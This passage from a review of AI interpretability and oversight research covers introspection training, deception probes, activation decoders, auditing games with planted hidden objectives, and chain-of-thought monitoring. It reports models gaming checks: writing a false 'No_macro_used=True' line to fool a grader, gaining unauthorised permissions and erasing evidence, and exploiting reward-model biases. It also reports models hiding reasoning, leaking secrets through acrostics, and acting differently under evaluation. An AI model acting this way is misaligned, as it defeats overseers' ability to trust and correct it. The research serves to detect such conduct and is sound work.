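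The model's explanations also followed behaviour that it acquired from other, simultaneous training. Developers could therefore reuse a fixed set of training explanations instead of regenerating them after every change. Guo and colleagues also got the effect with training explanations from a similar model in another family. They are less sure what causes it. They hypothesise that the training explanations must agree well enough with the model's current behaviour throughout training, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, gave evidence against this.

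Geiping's models passed a similar test. When training had changed the top expert for a word, they mostly reported the new one. He also tried changing a state without changing the text. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process several conversations together, which can make the router switch between two nearly tied experts. The trained model could name one of the two, but it was effectively guessing which one the router had chosen.

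Under Geiping's definition, a natural change in the model's state should change its report even when the visible text stays the same. The near-tie test checks this most directly, and the model failed it. But the differences in that test are tiny, so the model may have failed only because its reports are not precise enough to pick them up.

Larger changes gave better results. When Geiping altered the routing, which had not happened in training, models that had completed both training stages still named the imposed expert more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one. Altering the routing makes the test unusually hard, because it can also disrupt whatever calculation produces the report.

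### Looking for a shared cause

A model's report on its behaviour can be accurate, and even change when the behaviour changes, without being caused by that behaviour. The model might have learned the behaviour and a description of it separately from the same training data. Geiping cites Morris and Plunkett, who argue that tests of introspection need to rule this out.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the shared cause directly. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. For example, Prometheus might choose between hotels that differ in room size, noise and three other attributes. The model learned from examples of choices that maximised

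score(option) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the option's value on an attribute, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range, and pᵢ is the weight the character gives it. As in the earlier study by Plunkett and colleagues, the weights were random and the training never mentioned them.

In separate conversations, the model had to state the five weights it thought it was using. The researchers call the correlation between these stated weights and the weights implied by its choices *faithfulness*. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by Qwen3 32B's choices correlated well with the target weights (0.82), but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation with the target weights had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although no training had rewarded the model for describing its preferences.

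The researchers suspected that the model had begun to store its preferences where its existing mechanisms for describing things could use them. When they removed the trained weights layer by layer, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the later version than in the first. They then tried to cause this shift deliberately in Qwen3 14B, which could not report its preferences accurately after training on all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but training only later layers did not.

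Some models behaved differently. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports tended to contradict their choices. In Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports either developed together with good choices or did not develop at all.

For their blinded test, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the early version of Qwen3 32B and the other from the late version, and they trained both on the same choices for a new character. Both chose well, but only the model built on the late version reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, without checking whether the reports were true.

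The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The 38th layer was the most important for reports in both groups. For choices, the most important layer was the 38th in the accurate models and the 49th in the inaccurate ones. These estimates can mislead, so the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and observed the effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the trained effect.

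The two groups differed in accuracy but also in how long their starting model had trained, so the similarity might reflect the extra training. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by comparing characters within the early version of Qwen, which reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others'. The correlation between accuracy and similarity was 0.197, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375, and they call it a sign of life rather than a finding in its own right.

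Scores within the two groups also overlapped, so the test cannot reliably classify an individual model. The researchers consider high similarity good evidence of an accurate report but low similarity only weak evidence against one. A model with low similarity might also be a correct confabulator, whose report is true for reasons unrelated to its choices. The test requires white-box access and a task that elicits the behaviour in question.

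### Transfer to states nobody trained

Perez and Long hoped that training models on checkable questions would improve their answers to uncheckable ones. Geiping's models test this fairly directly, because everything they learned to report was checkable. The skill transferred well within the trained subject. The models could report routing after more turns of conversation than they had trained on, and could even report the routing behind their earlier answers about routing.

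It did not extend far beyond that subject. On Binder's test of how well a model predicts its own behaviour, the model scored 41.3% before training and between 38.4% and 39.9% after both training stages. Geiping also tested whether the model would detect injected concepts, as in Lindsey's experiments. Before training, it reported none. The version trained on next-word probabilities detected 20.6% of injections but also reported an injection in 34.9% of clean runs, so it had become more likely to say yes but no better at telling the difference. The version trained on all twelve types of question did a little better, detecting 11.5% of injections and reporting one in 8.0% of clean runs.

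*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports much broader transfer for questions about habits. The method trains models to describe a wide variety of behaviours that they learned in earlier training, and the skill extends to behaviours outside that set. The method has not been tested for whether it produces privileged access, as the paper acknowledges. An auditor could still use a model's reports as leads on what it has learned, then test those leads by examining its behaviour.

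An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognised a test has no correct answers to train it on and must rely on transfer. Training might also make the original problem worse. Geiping found a possible small increase in awareness of evaluation after routing training, using a set of questions about models' knowledge of their own situation. Li and colleagues warn that a system that better understands its own workings and circumstances could become better at behaving one way under evaluation and another in use.

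## Reading internal states directly

An evaluator with white-box access can look for signs of test recognition without asking the model anything. The evaluator records the model's activations while it works and interprets them with a separate tool. This tool can be a probe, which gives a score for one property, or an *activation decoder*, a second model that describes the activations in words.

### Training and scoring a probe

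The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activations h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples in which they know whether the model was deceptive, run them through the model and record h at a chosen layer and position in the text. They then adjust the probe's weights w and constant b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones.

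The researchers test the probe on examples left out of its training. They choose a threshold for p and measure the share of deceptive examples above it (the detection rate) and the share of honest examples above it (the false-alarm rate). A higher threshold lowers both rates. A common measure of the probe's performance across all thresholds is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one.

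A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the model was playing a character in all the deceptive examples and none of the honest ones, the probe may detect only role-play. It would still score well on new examples from the same collection. A more informative test would include honest role-play and kinds of deception that were missing from the training data.

### How often an alarm is right

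Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. A developer runs it on 100,000 responses, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive responses, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

Only about 9% of the probe's alarms are right. On a test set that is half deceptive, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right, so its test results could be very misleading about its performance in use. For half the alarms to be right when deception is this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

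The probe is still useful for deciding what to investigate, because it narrows 100,000 responses to 1,094 that include nearly all the deceptive ones. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, a response flagged by both would have about a 90% chance of being deceptive. However, a model might learn to produce activations that a probe misses.

### Decoders that answer questions

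A probe can detect only the property it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer any question about the original models' activations. The question to such an *activation oracle* begins with placeholders, one for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder, scaled to the same size:

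h → h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with answers known from the original text. Some were questions about the model's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

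An oracle can invent an answer based on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a response concerning electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They put the two options in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour the option it read last.

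An oracle's answer also comes without a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate one, using models trained to keep a secret word. If an auditor could list the possible answers, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the best method was to sample 20 answers and measure how often they agreed, after tuning the measure on five known secrets. An auditor without known cases can't do that tuning.

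*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an improved activation oracle that reads several layers and positions and is trained on a better set of conversations. According to the paper, these changes are a step in the right direction, but larger gains would probably come from a better basic training task, which nobody has yet found.

### Decoders that work without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation without needing a specific question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match.

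The researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

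The reconstruction score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. The descriptions therefore read like thoughts partly because the training examples did, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

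The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, so describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Many agents' sessions are longer than that, so the evaluator has to choose which parts to read.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, worked on this and other weaknesses using Qwen3 8B. The original autoencoder reads one layer at one position. Theirs reads 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions, and it did better on most of their tests. They also tried averaging activations over a stretch of text to save computation. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed mainly at the start of the model's reply, but it made invented information easier to find, because signs of invention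 appeared throughout the passage.

An auditor often has a fine-tuned copy of a model, and a decoder already exists for the original. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that existing autoencoders worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models without retraining. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

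*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation, which leaves less room for invention than free text does. To check that the ranking depends on the model's state, it keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different activation.

### Reconstruction and confabulation

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a street address can identify a house without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this doesn't make the description a correct account of what the activation does.

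There is evidence that a description can identify or reconstruct an activation well and still leave out useful information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar decoder. That decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that the reconstruction score kept rising with longer training, but after early gains the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems and when a book was written.

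The verbalizer might also pass information to the reconstructor in a code that readers can't detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether they were true. The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did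 not mention.

True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm anything important by another method.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to train the verbalizer out of making false claims, using Claude Opus 4.8 to reward accurate statements and penalise inaccurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained this way mentioned only a "likely university setting". Limiting the penalty to a short final phase of training made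 the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

However, the judge could reward only claims it could check against the passage or its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, the claims an evaluator needs most. A verbalizer that has learned to describe the text accurately might also describe the model's reasoning more accurately, but the training did not reward this.

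### Editing a description

Researchers can also change part of a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ between the two results to the model's activations:

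h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. It could also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general, without affecting any plan.

Their next experiment avoids that problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations.

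Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain answer, rather than a belief. An evaluator who wants to predict the model's choices may not need to decide which reading is right. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public API.

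### Comparison with the text alone

Activations contain a lot of information about the model's input text. A decoder might recover that text and answer questions from it, as any reader could, without revealing anything about the model's own processing.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier methods and questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. A trained decoder with access to the activations also scored 64%, and an untrained one scored 38%. The corresponding scores for Ministral 8B were 68%, 61% and 27%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on these reconstructions matched the trained decoder's on most of the tasks. When the decoder knew facts that the target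 model didn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

These results mean a decoder's correct answer is weak evidence of access to the model's internal state if the decoder could have inferred the answer from the text alone. Models with planted secrets provide a better test because the secret is in the model's weights and not in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one autoencoder to three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The autoencoder gave three different answers even though the text was identical, so recovering the text can't explain the differences.

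Bazzani and Mossing studied information that a model picks up from a text but can't report well. They asked Qwen3 8B for a blogger's age, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An evaluator should therefore give the text to the most capable model available before crediting a decoder with revealing something hidden.

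### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, developers train a model to have a secret or a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The developers know the answer, so they can score the investigation as a whole.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a well-known target for auditors in 2025. They first trained a language model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to discover that the model behaved oddly in order to please reward models by exploiting their errors.

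Automated auditors in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues could win using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into labelled features. But they failed when the tool had not been trained on the data used to create the model. This is a serious limitation for an outsider, who may not have the training data, and even for a developer who doesn't know which data caused the problem.

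Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained their natural-language autoencoder only on general text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known reward-model bias.

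The improvement is large, but the auditors still lost at least 85% of the games. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder that read a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never the general idea of exploiting reward models. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the older rules undervalued. The change seems reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

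When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, including those about the invented study, they did well by searching, and the autoencoder didn't help. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found in any version of the game. It mainly helped them connect behaviour they had already noticed to a motive.

### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on a set of secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues created in 2025. One group of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. Others had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and still others followed encoded instructions without revealing them.

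For the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The best black-box method had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is", which avoids the model's training to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret. For each kind, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, chose the better one using separate prompts, and reported its result.

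### Black-box and white-box tools on 56 models

A tool can look unusually good when it is tested on only one target. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or invented documents describing them. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better.

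An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the target, and in each condition it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated every investigation 16 times, with these average results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
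| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations, although commercial services don't always allow these ways of prompting. Without the helper model, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator's results evidently depended more on having many varied prompts than on having a new way to send them.

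The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Activation oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools, while sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of target model.

Even the best black-box tools' success depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

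Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into the right hypothesis. The low white-box scores therefore partly reflect the investigator's limitations, and a more capable one might do better. Still, the scores show that access to activations doesn't automatically help, which matters for the policy case for white-box access.

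### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets, like injected concepts, may be unusually easy to detect because they are unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for ideas that seem out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part had the effect.

Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders could help predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions from a transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions over using the transcript alone. The result was the same for both models studied, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

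The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither a wider input nor longer training improved the result, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

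Supporters of decoders reply that decoders are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In one example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw references to Russian in the decoder's descriptions well before the model's answer and suspected a fault in the model's training data. They then found translated questions paired with untranslated answers, which confirmed their suspicion without relying on the decoder.

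Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases of this kind and found that Opus could guess every cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the decoder was necessary. But an investigator without a decoder may have many plausible guesses to check, so a tool that ranks the right one near the top can still save a lot of work.

### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

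Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its safety assessments of Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that both models sometimes appeared to believe they were being tested without saying so in their output. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that a program expands into longer commands. The model used a macro and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The decoder's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, but this reasoning did not appear in the model's visible output.

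Anyone with the script can see that the line is false. The decoder adds a motive, which is harder to confirm. Bazzani and Mossing describe another case from the same model's assessment, in which an early version found a way to gain permissions it did not have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Here too, the actions support the interpretation but do not prove it.

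### Measuring and suppressing evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness more systematically in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random positions from the model's responses in each transcript, obtained a description for each position, and had a grader model look for references to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. The share of transcripts counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

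Anthropic gives some of the individual rates. The descriptions indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. In a sample of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, two (4%) were flagged, but both were about designing evaluations.

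These rates are useful for comparing tests but don't show how often the model recognised a test. Sampling 100 positions instead of 50 would probably have produced higher rates. The method can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the decoder detected any suspicion. Even descriptions of positions right next to such a remark did not mention the suspicion. Finding no suspicion with the decoder is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

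Using the verbalizer has an advantage over asking the model afterwards. The verbalizer receives only one activation from the time of the response, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has less opportunity to reach conclusions that the model had not reached.

During the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic also tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers shifted its activations, much as in concept injection, using the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt that did not. Shifting them towards awareness increased the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations tried, and shifting them away reduced it. In a separate set of nine alignment tests, the model showed almost no awareness on six even without suppression. On the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced both the decoder's readings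 of awareness and the model's own remarks about being tested.

Šekrst and Geld object that these experiments can't show that the state is a belief about being tested, because a state representing an artificial-looking prompt or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. This is a good reason not to call the readings the model's beliefs, but it matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether good behaviour depends on the signs of a test. Whatever the state represents, the evaluator can suppress it, run the test again and see whether the behaviour gets worse. As a control, the evaluator would also need to push the model's activations by the same amount in random directions, since any disturbance to them might change how the model behaves.

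## Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought is already in words, so an evaluator can read it without a probe or a decoder. Developers often use a monitor model to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes running a monitor over the reasoning text from a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5. On an internal test set, 81% of the cases it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of all the deceptive cases. The 81% may not hold in real use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

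### When a task needs the text

An ordinary language model can compute only a limited number of steps for each token. To solve a problem that takes more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that the reasoning text of models trained to reason this way can therefore be part of the computation. It gives less weight to text from older models that users only prompt to think aloud, because training pushes that text, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless.

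A model doesn't need written reasoning for an easy task. It can work out the answer in its activations, then write a plausible justification or no reasoning at all. Even on a hard task, it can write out most of the steps and omit the fact that decided the answer.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test of this distinction, in which models got clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, but it helps less in determining whether a model recognised a test, since a model may notice an artificial setup without writing out any steps.

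### The hint test

Researchers can test whether reasoning text omits a cause of the model's answer by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question many times, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor chose D. If the model now picks D much more often, the hint must have caused the increase, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with stockings used the same logic, with position on the table in place of the hint.

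Turpin and colleagues tested models this way in 2023, and Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. In both studies, models often followed a hint without mentioning it. METR's clue experiment suggests this is partly because copying a suggested answer takes almost no reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) presents more realistic versions of the test in which a professor gives a tip on an exam question. In one, a model diagnoses a patient from case notes, with or without the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.

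The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how OpenAI's newest flagship model did on this test. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but Astra's reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed.

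### Three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues test reasoning text for monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can identify one specific fact about the model's behaviour. They don't require the text to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A model that multiplies two long numbers may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a reader who knows this can still follow the calculation.

In *intervention tests*, such as the hint test, researchers change something in the prompt, measure the effect on the model's behaviour, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. The researchers always tell the monitor that the model received the hint, even when it did not, so the monitor can't get the answer from its instructions.

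*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one physics problem, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle. Experts listed three methods, each using named principles such as time dilation. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor looks for that method in the model's written reasoning. A future model could use a method that the experts missed.

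*Outcome-property tests* check whether a monitor can detect a fact about the result that researchers can establish without reading the model's reasoning. For example, researchers may set a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this. These tests need a clear definition of misbehaviour. In two of them, monitors often flagged failed attempts at sabotage, which the answer key counted as innocent, so Guan and colleagues had to filter the cases.

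### Working out a score

Guan and colleagues score each test with g-mean². In its basic form, this is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

Scores on hint tests need adjusting because the model would sometimes have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer, D, 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it caused at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets the maximum detection score.

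Now suppose the monitor flags only 48% of the D answers. It correctly leaves alone 81% of the runs in which the model saw the hint but chose something else, and all the runs without a hint. (These three figures are illustrative.) Its score is

detection = 0.48 ÷ (0.60/0.85) = 0.68

g-mean² = 0.68 × √(0.81 × 1.00) ≈ 0.61

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. If the model reasons clearly in French and the monitor can't read French, the score will be low.

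Chance can also distort a monitor's score. In the original study, the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to collapse late in one training run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise. The researchers had run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and about half of interventions with no real effect will appear to have one by chance. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. Under this rule, too few questions show a real effect late in training to calculate a score.

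### Length, training and follow-up questions

Monitors generally did better when the model wrote more. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer, and monitors that saw everything usually did best. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model could match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, although this takes more computation.

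OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other developers' models in the comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading reasoning in a familiar style.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting good results, could in principle teach it to compress its written reasoning or leave parts out. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the second run. These changes largely matched changes in the length of the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the same score during the training of two other models. It also tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, since a monitor might do well on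 text that the model did not use.

Guan and colleagues also trained models to hide their reasoning, to see whether the tests would detect it. When they rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that revealed little, its score on them fell sharply. Its chains of thought became shorter, and some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised reasoning that mentioned any of three specific topics, and scores dropped on only one of their 13 evaluations, so a developer with a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the drop.

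Follow-up questions can also improve monitorability after a task is over. When Guan and colleagues asked the model such questions and gave its new reasoning to the monitor, scores rose substantially on many of the tests, though they call this finding preliminary. The method has the same weakness as AISI's post-hoc questioning, but here the monitor can weigh the new reasoning against the original text.

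### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, many of which are empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on the diagnosis test with the patient's opinion and on a test of destructive actions.

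Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but the improvement was not always real. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential sales figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it was worse at hiding them. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler places such as acrostics and image captions.

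Astra is also much better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by asking ordinary questions with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the trivia question it had been asked. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered the question correctly.

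This ability grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, but outsiders cannot verify this.

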